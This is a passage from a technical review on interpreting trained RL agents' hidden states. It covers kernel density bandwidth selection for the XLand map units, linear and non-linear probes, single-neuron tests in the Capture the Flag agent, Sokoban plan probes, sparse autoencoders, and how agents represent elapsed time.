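That choice suits balanced accuracy. Let $A$ be the set of activity levels at which a classifier answers "true". Its balanced accuracy is the average of two areas:

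$$\text{BA} = \frac12\int_A f_1 + \frac12\int_{\text{not }A} f_0 = \frac12 + \frac12\int_A (f_1 - f_0)$$

This is largest when $A$ contains every level at which $f_1 - f_0$ is positive and none at which it is negative. This choice of $A$ is the XLand rule, except that the rule uses estimated densities. It is also a continuous version of the best colour threshold for the whole map.

The best possible balanced accuracy is 1 minus half the area that lies under both density curves, so at 75% the two densities still share half their area. If both were bell curves of the same width, their centres would be only 1.35 standard deviations (SD) apart. Such a unit carries information about the property, but many individual states would fall on the wrong side of the cut-off.

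### Estimating a density

A histogram estimates a density by counting points in bins, and its shape depends on where the bins begin. Kernel density estimation places a small bump on each data point instead and averages the bumps. Sheather gives the formula for $n$ points $X_1,\dots,X_n$:

$$\hat f_h(x) = \frac{1}{nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x-X_i}{h}\right)$$

The kernel $K$ sets the shape of each bump, and the bandwidth $h$ sets its width. The XLand analysis uses a standard bell curve as the kernel. With three points at 1, 2 and 4 and a bandwidth of 1, the bumps have heights of 0.242, 0.399 and 0.054 at $x=2$, so the estimate there is their average, 0.232. According to Sheather, the shape of the kernel has little practical effect, while the bandwidth is critically important.

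A wide bandwidth causes bias. The estimate at $x$ mixes in the density of the surroundings, which flattens peaks and fills valleys. A narrow bandwidth causes variance, because only a few points lie near $x$ and another sample would have put them elsewhere. For a bell-shaped kernel, the approximate sizes are

$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{h^2}{2} f''(x), \qquad \text{variance} \approx \frac{f(x)}{2\sqrt{\pi}\,nh}$$

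The second derivative $f''$ measures how sharply the density bends. Where the density is straight, the excess on one side cancels the shortfall on the other, and smoothing does no harm. Squaring the bias, adding the variance and integrating over all $x$ gives the total error:

$$\text{error}(h) \approx \frac{1}{2\sqrt{\pi}\,nh} + \frac{h^4}{4}R, \qquad R = \int f''(x)^2\,dx$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $h$ to zero gives the best bandwidth:

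$$h^5 = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{\pi}\,R\,n}$$

The best bandwidth shrinks slowly as data accumulate, and halving it takes 32 times as many points. The formula also contains $R$, which depends on the density the analyst is trying to estimate.

### Silverman's rule

The quickest way out is to pretend that the data are normal. The lecture notes *Kernel Density Estimation in Practice* work out the integral for a normal density with standard deviation $\sigma$ as $R = 3/(8\sqrt{\pi}\,\sigma^5)$. Substituting this into the formula gives $h^5 = 4\sigma^5/(3n)$, or

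$$h \approx 1.06\,\sigma\,n^{-1/5}$$

Simulations that Sheather cites found this bandwidth usually too wide. Silverman's *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis* (1986) had already recommended a smaller factor, to reduce the risk of merging two peaks into one, together with a more cautious measure of spread:

$$h = 0.9\,\min\!\left(\text{SD},\ \frac{\text{IQR}}{1.34}\right) n^{-1/5}$$

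IQR is the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the data. For a normal distribution, it is about 1.35 times the standard deviation, so the two measures nearly agree once the IQR is divided by that factor. A few extreme values can inflate the standard deviation but hardly change the IQR, so taking the smaller measure keeps the bandwidth small.

Stooke and colleagues used "Silverman's rule", but the name can refer to either formula. The default in the statistics software R is the 0.9 version, which R Documentation's *bandwidth* attributes to page 48 of Silverman's book. *Kernel smoothing*, from the documentation of the OpenTURNS library, uses Silverman's name for the 1.06 version, which is the best bandwidth for normal data. The Python library statsmodels calls its 1.06 version Scott's rule and combines it with the smaller of the two measures of spread. The two factors differ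 by 18%, which is enough to change a borderline result.

### Where the rule fails

The documentation of the Python package KDEpy recommends the rule for data with one peak and a nearly normal shape. A map unit's activity may not have that shape. For example, the states in which the goal is not satisfied include both long searches and moments just before success, and these may lie at quite different distances from a prototype.

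Take an invented sample of 1,000 values, half of them around −2 and half around +2, each half with a standard deviation of 0.3. The overall standard deviation is 2.02, mostly because the peaks are far apart. The quartiles fall near −2 and +2, so IQR/1.34 is about 2.99 and the minimum provides no protection. The rule gives

$$h = 0.9 \times 2.02 \times 1000^{-1/5} \approx 0.46,$$

which is wider than either peak. Applied to one peak alone, with its 500 points and its own spread, the rule gives about 0.08. At a bandwidth of 0.46, both peaks remain visible, but each spreads from a standard deviation of 0.3 to about 0.55 and loses almost half its height.

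A second difficulty is deciding what sample size to use in the rule. The XLand recording holds about 90,000 early states, which gives a bandwidth of 0.09 SD (again by simple arithmetic, assuming roughly normal activity). But these states come from only 3,000 episodes, about 30 from each. If the agent stands still for half an episode, its 30 hidden states may be nearly identical, so the sample would hold closer to 3,000 independent values. With 3,000 values, the rule gives a bandwidth of 0.18 SD, twice as wide.

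The wider bandwidth may not be right. Hall, Lahiri and Truong (1995), in *On bandwidth choice for density estimation with dependent data*, found that even for some strongly dependent sequences, the best bandwidth for independent data remains a good choice when the sample is large. A likely explanation is that much of the error caused by dependence is the same at every bandwidth, so it doesn't affect which one is best. Their data are functions of a Gaussian process, a standard model of random variation over time. Near copies within an episode are a harder case because they fall under the same bump and behave like a smaller sample, which favours a wider bandwidth. The appropriate width for the XLand data therefore probably lies between 0.09 and 0.18 SD.

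The rule fails most completely in high dimensions. The formula in the XLand appendix writes the density as a function of $x$, the symbol that the main text uses for a whole vector of activations. Taken literally, this would mean estimating a density over the 256 numbers of the LSTM's output. The normal-reference bandwidth in $d$ dimensions is

$$h = \left(\frac{4}{(d+2)\,n}\right)^{1/(d+4)} \text{SD}$$

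With $d=256$ and $n=90{,}000$, the bandwidth is about 0.94 SD in every direction. Each bump is then almost as wide as the whole cloud of data, so the estimate shows hardly any structure. Halving the bandwidth would take $2^{260}$ times as many states. Real hidden states usually vary along far fewer than 256 independent directions, which makes the problem less extreme, but it is still a good reason to reduce each state to one number before estimating a density. The XLand paper's caption is consistent with this reduction, since it describes the plotted curves as densities of a unit's activity.

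### What the bandwidth does to the classifier

A classifier can work well even when its density estimates are inaccurate. Its answer changes only where the two density curves cross, so errors elsewhere matter only if they are large enough to create another crossing. Near a crossing, a small error does little harm because the two densities are almost equal there, and either answer is nearly as good. Hall and Kang show that the extra classification error from using estimated densities grows with the square of the estimation error at the crossing points.

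An extra crossing can matter more. In this invented example, activity is the distance to a prototype. The true states have distances around 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Nine tenths of the false states have distances around 4, with a standard deviation of 1. The remaining tenth cluster around 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A few long episodes in which the agent stood still could produce this cluster. The table uses the same bandwidth $h$ for both densities and averages each estimate over many samples. This average is easy to compute because smoothing a normal density with a bell curve adds $h^2$ to its variance.

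| Bandwidth | Distances labelled "true" | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy without the narrow group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | below 1.04, and from 1.28 to 2.86 | 89.6% | 89.2% |
| 0.3 | below 2.91 | 87.1% | 91.4% |
| 0.6 | below 3.02 | 86.6% | 90.8% |

At a bandwidth of 0.1, the narrow group produces a second and a third crossing, and the classifier labels a band in the middle of the true states "false". At 0.3, the group is no longer distinct and only one crossing remains. The main crossing moves by only 0.16 over the whole table. The small bandwidth does 2.5 percentage points better than the middle one if the narrow group is part of the agent's general behaviour, but 2.2 points worse if the group came from a few odd episodes and is missing from new ones.

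With a bell-shaped kernel and one shared bandwidth, widening the bandwidth can remove crossings between the two densities but never add any. This guarantee doesn't hold when each density has its own bandwidth, as is normally the case under Silverman's rule. For example, two bell curves of equal width cross once, but smoothing only one of them makes it wider, and they then cross twice. The second crossing is usually so far out that few states reach it, though it can be closer if one class is small and gets a wide bandwidth.

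The best bandwidth for classification can also differ from the best one for estimating a density. Hall and Kang studied two densities of a single variable. If the curves cross once and bend in the same direction there, smoothing shifts both of them the same way and the errors can cancel. The bandwidths can then be much wider, shrinking in proportion to $n^{-1/9}$ instead of $n^{-1/5}$. For 3,000 independent states, these factors are 0.41 and 0.20. If the curves bend in opposite directions or cross several times, the usual $n^{-1/5}$ is generally right. In the XLand analysis, Silverman's rule therefore gives too wide a bandwidth when a class has several peaks, and may give too narrow a one when each class forms a single simple hump.

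### Other ways to choose, or to avoid choosing

Cross-validation uses the data to choose the bandwidth. The most common form leaves out one point at a time, estimates the density from the rest, and picks the bandwidth whose estimates fit the omitted points best by a squared-error measure. It doesn't assume that the data are normally distributed, but the bandwidth it picks varies a great deal from sample to sample. In Sheather's example of 500 points drawn from a standard normal distribution, the best bandwidth was 0.315, but cross-validation picked 0.059 and produced a curve with many false peaks.

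Dependence between observations can make this worse. *Kernel Density Estimation for Dynamical Systems* (2016) notes that it can lead cross-validation to choose much too little smoothing. In the XLand recording, leaving out one state would leave its near copies from the same episode in the sample, and very narrow bumps on those copies would predict the missing state almost perfectly. Hart and Vieu, in *Data-Driven Bandwidth Choice for Density Estimation Based on Dependent Data* (1990), proved that ordinary cross-validation still finds the best bandwidth in the limit of unlimited data if dependence fades quickly enough. The method left room for improvement in their simulations with strongly correlated samples of ordinary size, and they proposed an extended version of the leave-out technique. For agent recordings, the natural extension is to leave out a whole episode at a time.

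The Sheather–Jones method, from *A Reliable Data-Based Bandwidth Selection Method for Kernel Density Estimation* (1991), uses the formula for the best bandwidth but estimates the bending term $R$ from the data, with a second bandwidth, rather than from a normal curve. It then solves for an $h$ consistent with that estimate. On Sheather's normal sample it gave 0.277, close to the ideal. Sheather also tried it on golfers' average putts per round from 1980 and 2001, pooled into one sample of 350 values. The resulting curve had two peaks, matching the two years, whereas cross-validation gave at least four. Jones, Marron and Sheather (1996) recommend this type of method as the most reliable overall, though Sheather notes that it smooths too much when a density bends sharply in some places and gently in others. The method is a better default than Silverman's rule for a map unit whose activity may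 have several peaks, but it does not correct for repeated states from the same episode.

All of these methods are designed to estimate the densities accurately. An analyst who cares only about the labels could instead choose the two bandwidths together to maximise classification accuracy. *Efficient Photometric Selection of Quasars from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey* did this to separate quasars from stars, scoring each pair of bandwidths by leave-one-out accuracy. Hall and Kang show that this criterion is a poor guide to the best bandwidths, because it depends on the few points near where the two densities cross. They recommend a bootstrap, which draws artificial samples from heavily smoothed versions of the two densities and picks the bandwidths with the lowest expected error on them. In their simulations, with samples of 20 to 200 points, these bandwidths shrank with sample size at close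 to the predicted rates. Their objection matters less if the goal is only a good classifier, since many bandwidths give nearly the same accuracy.

For a single map unit, there may be no need for a density at all. A plain threshold labels every state within a certain distance of the prototype "true". The analyst can choose the distance $t$ that maximises

$$F_1(t) - F_0(t),$$

where $F_1$ and $F_0$ are the shares of true and false states that lie within $t$. This choice also maximises balanced accuracy among all such thresholds, because balanced accuracy equals one half plus half that difference. Hall and Kang describe a closely related rule from 1954 and point out that its error approaches the optimum more slowly than that of a good kernel classifier. But it has no bandwidth, and its meaning is clear: hidden states near this prototype tend to have the property. A logistic regression on the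 distance, with both classes given equal total weight, also yields a single cut-off, along with a graded probability.

The threshold cannot represent a band of "false" distances inside a "true" region, so it would miss such a band if one existed. This is hardly a weakness when the claim is that a single map unit encodes a property, because it would be strange for such a unit to indicate the property at distances of 1 and 2 but not at 1.2.

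### Checking whether the bandwidth matters

Sheather advises drawing a family of density estimates, with bandwidths on both sides of a sensible central value, and never relying on a single estimate. *Classification with the pot-pot plot* (2016) does the equivalent for classifiers by varying the bandwidth over a wide range in logarithmic steps and plotting the classification error against it.

For the four XLand units, a replicator could fit the densities on half of the episodes and score them on the other half, keeping all states from one episode in the same half. They could then plot the scores for bandwidths from a quarter of Silverman's value to four times it. The plot should also list the crossing points, since the score can stay stable while the set of states labelled "true" changes. A very wide shared bandwidth is a useful reference because both curves become bell-shaped with nearly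 equal width, and the classifier assigns each state to the class with the nearer mean.

If the balanced accuracy stays above 75% at every bandwidth tried and one crossing remains in about the same place, the choice of bandwidth matters little and the plain threshold should score about the same. If the density-based classifier clearly beats the threshold, its advantage must come from extra crossings. The replicator can then check which episodes the states between those crossings came from. A band with states from hundreds of episodes may reflect something the agent regularly does, whereas one with states from only three or four probably arose by chance in the recording.

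## What do supervised probes and single-neuron tests show that clustering does not?

The distance between a hidden state and a map unit's prototype reduces the state to one number, determined by the clustering. A supervised probe uses labels to determine the number instead. A single-neuron test is stricter because one coordinate of the agent's memory has to carry the variable by itself. DeepMind used both methods on an agent that played Capture the Flag, three years before the XLand paper.

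### Linear and non-linear probes

The usual linear probe is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates into a probability:

$$P(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $y$ is the label, $w$ holds one weight per network unit, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the same squashing function as in an LSTM's gates. Training picks the $w$ and $b$ that give the correct labels the highest probability. In the balanced version, the true cases together count as much as the false cases together.

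A linear probe's prediction changes where $w \cdot h + b = 0$, which is a straight line in two dimensions and a flat surface in more. The probe therefore detects a variable that becomes more likely along one direction. It does badly when the states where the variable is true lie in a band between two groups where it is false, or when the variable depends on a combination of two others.

A non-linear probe adds a layer in between:

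$$P(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma\big(v \cdot \max(0,\ Wh + c) + b\big)$$

Each row of $W$ computes a weighted sum, and the maximum replaces negative results with zero. With enough rows, the boundary can take almost any shape. For a hidden state of 256 numbers, a linear probe has 257 parameters, while a non-linear one with 100 rows has 25,801, so fitting it reliably takes far more independent episodes.

The extra flexibility of a non-linear probe also makes its success harder to interpret. Suppose the red door in the key-and-door task can be on the left or the right, and the hidden state records its position separately from the goal colour. A non-linear probe can combine the two facts to predict whether the goal door is on the left, even if the agent has never combined them.

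Whether a linear or non-linear probe is more informative depends partly on the layers that follow the memory. In the agent that Jaunet and colleagues studied, a single layer computes each action's score as a weighted sum of the hidden state, so it has the same limits as a linear probe. The XLand agent has several non-linear layers after its LSTM, so a variable that a linear probe misses could still affect its next action.

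### Two cases where the methods disagree

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first tracks the agent's position and is spread evenly from −5 to 5. The second averages 0.3 when the goal is red and −0.3 when it is blue, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each colour. A linear probe that ignores the first coordinate and splits the second at zero identifies the goal's colour correctly in 99.9% of states.

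K-means with ten clusters divides the position into ten slices, because this reduces the distances to the prototypes most. Each slice contains as many red-goal states as blue-goal ones, so the clusters predict the goal no better than chance. With 40 clusters, k-means would also separate the two goals, but a hidden state that varied along more directions would need many more clusters.

In the opposite case, the first coordinate is 1 for a red goal and −1 for a blue one, and the second is 1 when the red door is on the left and −1 when it is on the right. With a little noise, the states form four tight groups:

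| Goal | Red door | Hidden state near | Goal door on the left? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Left | (1, 1) | yes |
| Red | Right | (1, −1) | no |
| Blue | Left | (−1, 1) | no |
| Blue | Right | (−1, −1) | yes |

K-means with four clusters finds these groups, and labelling them afterwards predicts the last column perfectly. The best straight line classifies only three of the four groups correctly, for a balanced accuracy of 75%. Logistic regression does even worse. Because the groups are equally large and symmetrical, its best weights are zero, and it gives every state a probability of one half. A non-linear probe solves the problem with two rows, which compute $\max(0, h_1+h_2)$ and $\max(0, -h_1-h_2)$. Their sum is about 2 when the goal door is on the left and about 0 otherwise.

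### The Capture the Flag agent

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018; journal version 2019), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents on a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two compete for five minutes. A player scores by taking the flag from the opponents' base and carrying it home. If an opponent tags the carrier, the flag drops and is "stray" until somebody touches it.

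The main agent, FTW ("For The Win"), learned in a population of 30 agents over about 450,000 games and won more often than strong human players. Its memory includes two LSTMs, one updating at every step and the other roughly every 5 to 20 steps. It also has an external store it can read and write, but the probes used only the LSTMs' hidden states.

Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?", and asked each at five time offsets from −20 to +20 frames, giving 200 features. They fitted a balanced logistic regression for each feature on 4.5 million game situations. They split the recordings into three parts by episode and tested each probe on episodes it had not been fitted on. Stooke and colleagues describe no such split for the XLand maps.

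In the best-known result, a probe for the feature "both flags are stray" reached an area under the ROC curve of 91% for FTW and 70% for an agent trained by self-play (against copies of itself). The gap is hard to attribute to a single cause because the self-play agent has only one LSTM, learned from a fixed scheme of game points instead of FTW's evolved rewards, and was a much weaker player. An FTW agent with random weights is a better guide to what training contributed. It is included in the figure with the full results, but only the self-play comparison appears in the paper's text.

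Jaderberg and colleagues report that FTW encoded features of the past particularly well, but the time offsets are too short to show much about long-term memory. The game runs at 60 frames per second and the agent acts 15 times per second, so an offset of 20 frames is a third of a second, or 1.3 seconds if "frame" means an agent step. A flag that was stray a second ago is usually still stray, so a probe that decodes the present accurately will also do well on the recent past.

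The inputs may also supply much of the information about flags. The screen shows the flags' status to every player, and the agent receives its previous reward as an input. That reward depends on 13 kinds of event, including a teammate picking up the flag. The probe scores do not show whether the agent learns of the event from the reward and then remembers it, or simply reads the display at every step.

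The Capture the Flag result is better evidence than the XLand result that such features can emerge without direct supervision, because nobody trained the FTW agent on the answers to the 40 questions, whereas the XLand agent's LSTM learned partly from the simulator's record of which relations held. As FTW's training progressed, the probes first succeeded on features of the agent's own base, then on the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and only later on tagging and the teammate's situation.

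### Two kinds of picture

Jaderberg and colleagues also plotted the hidden states with t-SNE, a method that places points on a plane so that close neighbours in the original space stay close. The points formed clusters that matched combinations of flag status, the type of room the agent was in, and whether it was waiting to return to the game after being tagged. t-SNE received no labels, so these facts must account for much of the variation between neighbouring hidden states, although distances between clusters on such a plot can be misleading.

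Another figure arranges network units instead of hidden states. These "neural response maps" place units with similar activity near each other and colour each one by its response to a feature $y$:

$$r_i = \mathbb{E}[h_i \mid y=1] - \mathbb{E}[h_i \mid y=0]$$

The response map shows the difference between each unit's average activity when the feature is true and when it is false. These values can differ from the weights of a linear probe. Suppose one unit's activity is the feature (0 or 1) plus the agent's speed, another's is just the speed, and speed is unrelated to the feature. The second unit has a value of zero on the response map, but a probe gives it a large negative weight because subtracting it from the first unit leaves exactly the feature.

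The study's third unsupervised analysis used only the game record, not the agents' memory. It described each two-second segment of play by 56 yes-or-no facts per step and sorted the segments into 32 clusters, which included tactics such as waiting in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear. The analysis needs no memory data, so it also works for human players, whose memories nobody can record in the same way.

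### One neuron and the 97% rule

To test single network units, Jaderberg and colleagues recorded 100 episodes of 4,500 steps each against a team of scripted bots. For each feature, they fitted a decision tree with a single split. Such a tree considers every unit and every threshold, and it picks the split that gives the purest groups. The measure of impurity is

$$G = 2q(1-q),$$

where $q$ is the share of states in a group for which the feature is true. $G$ is 0 when all states in the group agree and 0.5 when they are evenly divided. The tree minimises the average of $G$ over the two groups, weighted by their size, and then labels each group with its majority answer. If more than 97% of the 450,000 labels are right, the unit counts as "distinctly selective".

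The criterion uses plain accuracy, so its strictness depends on how common the feature is. In the worst case, all the errors fall on the true states:

| Feature is true in | Accuracy of always answering "false" | True cases that a 97% accurate test can miss | Balanced accuracy in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of states | 98% | all | 50% |
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 70% |
| 10% | 90% | 30% | 85% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 97% |

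Any feature that is true in less than 3% of states passes automatically, because the tree can label both groups "false". The tree still selects a unit, since some split nearly always reduces the impurity a little, but that unit only needs to separate the rare cases slightly better than the other units do.

How much this matters depends on the feature. The paper's examples include a unit that is active exactly when the agent's teammate holds the flag, and another that tracks whether an opponent holds a flag. A strong team scores many times in five minutes, so its players probably carry the flag for much more than 3% of the game. Opponents may hold a flag less often in these recordings, since FTW beat this level of bot almost every time.

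But the paper also plots each unit's activity separately for each game situation, so the plots do not depend on how common a situation is. If a unit had passed only because its feature was rare, its curves would largely overlap. Jaderberg and colleagues describe the plotted units as distinctly selective for their situations, which supports the result for those units. Reporting balanced accuracy would have extended the check to every unit that passed.

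FTW had four highly selective units and the self-play agent had two, but this difference means little. A unit at 97.1% counts as highly selective while one at 96.9% does not. An agent's strength also affects how often each feature is true. If FTW's opponents rarely got hold of a flag, for example, the test for that feature would have been easier for FTW's units than for the self-play agent's.

After 45,000 training games, information about whether the teammate held the flag was spread over many units, but by about 200,000 games a single unit carried it. A linear probe can succeed at both stages, so its score alone would not be enough to detect the change. The information may have become concentrated because an LSTM can preserve a yes-or-no fact by holding a single coordinate's forget gate near 1.

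### Reading single elements by eye

DRLViz, built by Jaunet and colleagues, displays the agent's memory as a heat map with a row for each of the 128 elements and a column for each time step. Blue stands for negative values, orange for positive ones and grey for values near zero. The tool has no fixed criterion for selectivity, but the analyst can reorder the rows, for example by how much each element changed during a chosen interval, and compare them with the video and with labels such as "an item is in view".

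Three experts each spent 35 minutes with recordings of 20 episodes. The agent's four items were, in order, a green armour, a red armour, a health pack and a blue sphere. One expert, who had designed the agent's network and the task, found two elements that changed around the time the agent picked up the health pack and then kept their values. He read them as flags indicating that the agent should look for the sphere next.

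In an episode that began with the red armour in view, another expert found an element that was blue until the green armour came into view and orange from then on. He first took it to mean "has seen the green armour". But the element was grey at the start of a second episode, which began with no armour in view, and orange throughout a third, which began with the green armour in view. He concluded that it encoded whether the agent had seen an armour of either colour. He then added that it also recorded whether the agent had picked up the green armour, because it stayed orange after that even with the red armour in view.

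Three episodes were enough to overturn one interpretation, and the remaining 17 might have changed the next. A yes-or-no label also does not fit an element with three levels, and a tree with a single split would merge two of those levels. A better test would define each candidate meaning as a label, score all the labels on episodes the expert had not watched, and include cases where the labels differ. Jaunet and colleagues accept this limit and treat the experts' findings as hypotheses for statistical tests outside the tool.

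Browsing is most useful for suggesting labels that nobody had in mind. All three experts rated the t-SNE plot as the tool's most useful view. One of them used it to find a group of hidden states that ran from the start of an episode until the green armour came into view. He interpreted this group as the phase of looking for the first item.

### Choosing between the methods

K-means needs the number of clusters in advance. Density-based methods don't, because they look for crowded regions. DBSCAN starts a cluster wherever enough points lie within a chosen radius of each other and extends it as long as the surroundings stay crowded. HDBSCAN in effect tries all radii and keeps the clusters that persist as the radius changes. *SARL* (2026), which groups the reasoning steps of language models, uses k-means for mathematical problems, where the steps follow a regular order. For open-ended problems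 it uses HDBSCAN, because HDBSCAN infers the number of clusters and allows irregular shapes. HDBSCAN still needs a minimum cluster size, and it marks some points as noise.

Hierarchical clustering merges the closest groups step by step, and it also leaves the analyst with a choice, which is when to stop. For this reason, *Learning from the Test* (2026), which groups the trajectories of agents under test, reports its results at three stopping points. For a simulated walking robot, there were hundreds of patterns even at the coarsest of the three.

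| Method | Uses labels | Assumes | Tends to miss | Typical false positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-organising map | afterwards | nearby states mean similar things | small shifts | a region that depends on the starting prototypes |
| t-SNE | afterwards, as colours | close neighbours matter most | small shifts and the large-scale layout | islands cut from one continuous path |
| K-means | afterwards | compact clusters of known number | small shifts, long or curved groups | a smooth range cut into pieces |
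| DBSCAN, HDBSCAN | afterwards | sparse gaps between groups | groups linked by a trail of states | a dense spot where the agent stood still |
| Linear probe | in training | one direction carries the variable | bands and combinations | a correlated fact, or one visible in the current image |
| Non-linear probe | in training | plenty of independent episodes | variables with too few examples | a variable that the probe computes itself |
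| Single-unit test | to pick the unit and threshold | one coordinate carries the variable | variables spread over many units | a rare feature scored by plain accuracy |

An agent's hidden states are especially hard for density-based methods to cluster. The memory often changes gradually, so the states between two phases form a trail, and if the trail is dense enough, DBSCAN joins the two phases into one cluster.

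### Methods in use since 2025

The most detailed recent studies of recurrent agents use linear probes or read parts of the memory directly. Two of them examine the same type of agent, which plays Sokoban, a puzzle game where the player pushes boxes onto targets. Its memory is a stack of LSTM layers laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square in each layer. Each number belongs to a "channel", which is one feature repeated at every square, so a channel contains many network units.

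Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether this memory contains a plan. For each square, a linear probe had to predict in which direction the agent would next push a box off it, if ever. The probe computes one weighted sum per answer,

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g,$$

and picks the largest. Here $g$ holds the 32 numbers at that square, and $k$ is up, down, left, right or never. With only 160 weights, the probe has little room to work out a plan by itself. Bush and colleagues also probed the cell state instead of the hidden state, so a closed output gate could not conceal the information.

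The right answer for most squares is "never", so the researchers scored the probes by macro F1 instead of accuracy. F1 combines the share of true cases a probe finds with the share of its positive answers that are right, and macro F1 averages this score over the possible answers. Many false alarms lower macro F1 more than they lower balanced accuracy. The doorway probe with a balanced accuracy of 85%, for instance, has a macro F1 of only 0.59.

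The probes did far better on the agent's memory than on the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares hardly improved them, which suggests that the agent stores the plan for a square at that square. However, the whole Sokoban board is visible at every step, so the result is about the agent's planned moves, not its memory of things out of sight.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the same kind of plan without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels of one such agent by hand and labelled 75. In 59 channels, high activity at a square indicates the direction in which a box or the agent will move from there. Some of these channels predict moves up to about ten steps ahead, and others predict later moves. Taufeeque and colleagues add that earlier probes also put weight on channels that were only correlated with the plan. Logistic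 regression does this by design, because it uses every coordinate that improves the prediction, whatever that coordinate does in the network.

Researchers still cluster latent trajectories, the paths that an agent's internal states follow over an episode. *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) obtained 17 clusters from a policy's internal activity, but single clusters seemed to contain several kinds of behaviour, and the paper recommends reducing the number of dimensions before clustering. *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* (2026) clusters the robot's physical states and actions, which can reveal phases in how the robot moves but gives no direct evidence about memory.

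*Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) describes a recurrent network whose hidden state oscillated with a period of about four steps in episodes of about 500. Plots of its activity showed this oscillation but no phases of the task, and the paper concludes that the hidden states encode little about the task. That may be right, but a large oscillation would dominate any clustering even if a small, steady shift marked the task phase. A linear probe trained to predict the task phase could check for such a shift.

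Sparse autoencoders are the main newer alternative. Like clustering, they need no labels to begin with, but they look for directions instead of regions. An encoder turns each activity vector $h$ into a longer list $z$ of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds $h$ from the list. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one to minimise

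$$\lVert \hat h - h\rVert^2 + \beta \lVert z\rVert_1 + \alpha \lVert G(z) - \ell\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector $\hat h$, and the second penalises active features. The third rewards features that let a linear layer $G$ predict the agent's action scores $\ell$.

Tan and colleagues' agent is a Transformer, which rereads a record of recent steps instead of carrying a hidden state forward. It sorts shapes into four buckets under one of two hidden rules and has to infer the rule from which moves the game accepts. For a given bucket, Tan and colleagues selected the autoencoder features that, when active, coincided with a decision to use that bucket at least 80% of the time. At least one of these features was active in every decision that used the bucket, but also in many that did not, so only 51% of the decisions with an active feature used the bucket. The third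 term in the autoencoder's loss also trained it to represent buckets, since choosing a bucket is part of the action.

The large number of features also raises the risk of chance matches. Tan and colleagues describe a feature numbered 8,720, while the agent's activity vectors have only 256 coordinates. If each of 8,720 features were active in just five random decisions, and the four buckets were equally common, about eight or nine features would match any given bucket perfectly by chance. Requiring a minimum number of active cases, or checking the selected features on a second set of episodes, would remove most of these matches.

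Robotics researchers use sparse autoencoders because they expect single units to be uninformative. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) states that no single coordinate in robot policies has a meaning that a human can name, because the network represents more features than it has coordinates. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) gives the same reason for splitting a robot policy's activity into 2,048 features, of which at most 64 are active at once. However, single units are informative in some agents, including those trained on Capture the Flag and Sokoban. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) scored channels, probes and sparse-autoencoder features side by side in the recurrent Sokoban agent, which is a sensible way to test whether the more complicated method is needed.

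## How do trained agents represent elapsed time, episode phase and goals?

In a game such as Capture the Flag, time, position and success tend to change together, so it is hard to tell which of them an agent's hidden state represents. Some researchers therefore design tasks in which they set one variable, such as the length of an interval, the start of a phase or the correct choice, and then look for that variable in the agent's memory.

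### Three ways to keep time

Neuroscientists have found brain cells that track time in several ways, and researchers name units in artificial agents after them. A ramping cell becomes steadily more or less active over an interval. A time cell is active only around a particular moment, so time cells with different moments fire in sequence. An oscillating cell's activity repeats with a fixed period.

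| Pattern | Activity of network unit $i$ at step $t$ | Path of the hidden state | On a self-organising map | Linear probe for elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | $a_i + b_i t$ | a straight line | a smooth gradient from early to late | works, even with one unit |
| Time cells | $e^{-(t-t_i)^2/2w^2}$ | a curve that keeps turning in new directions | a trail of patches, each from a short stretch of time | works, but needs many units |
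| Oscillation | $\cos(2\pi t/P + \varphi_i)$ | a closed loop | a ring, where steps one period apart share a winning unit | fails over several cycles |

Here $t_i$ is the moment when a time cell peaks, $w$ is the width of the peak, $P$ is the period of an oscillation and $\varphi_i$ is its starting point in the cycle.

If ten time cells are each active for a different tenth of an interval, a probe that adds up the first five can always tell the first half from the second. The best single cell is active for only a fifth of the first half, so its balanced accuracy is 60%. Oscillating units can also mark time over long stretches if their periods differ. Two units with periods of 4 and 5 steps repeat their joint pattern only every 20 steps, but a probe must be non-linear to read the elapsed time from them.

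### A counter and a clock made of eye movements

In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) trained agents to reproduce a time interval. The agent controls a simulated gaze on a screen. A red cue flashes, and a yellow cue follows 10 to 100 frames (0.17 to 1.67 seconds) later. The agent must then wait the same length of time before looking at a target.

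The recurrent version, with an LSTM of 128 units, did this almost perfectly. It also succeeded on durations missing from its training, so it had learned a general rule. To find its clock, Deverett and colleagues computed the first principal component of the cell state, which is the direction along which the recorded states vary most. They averaged this component over trials with the same interval. It rose steadily after the red cue, turned at the yellow cue and fell back to its starting value in about the time it had taken to rise. In idealised form, with $t$ as the time since the red cue and $s$ as the interval,

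$$x(t) = \begin{cases} kt & \text{up to the yellow cue, } t \le s \\ k(2s - t) & \text{after it, } s < t \le 2s \end{cases}$$

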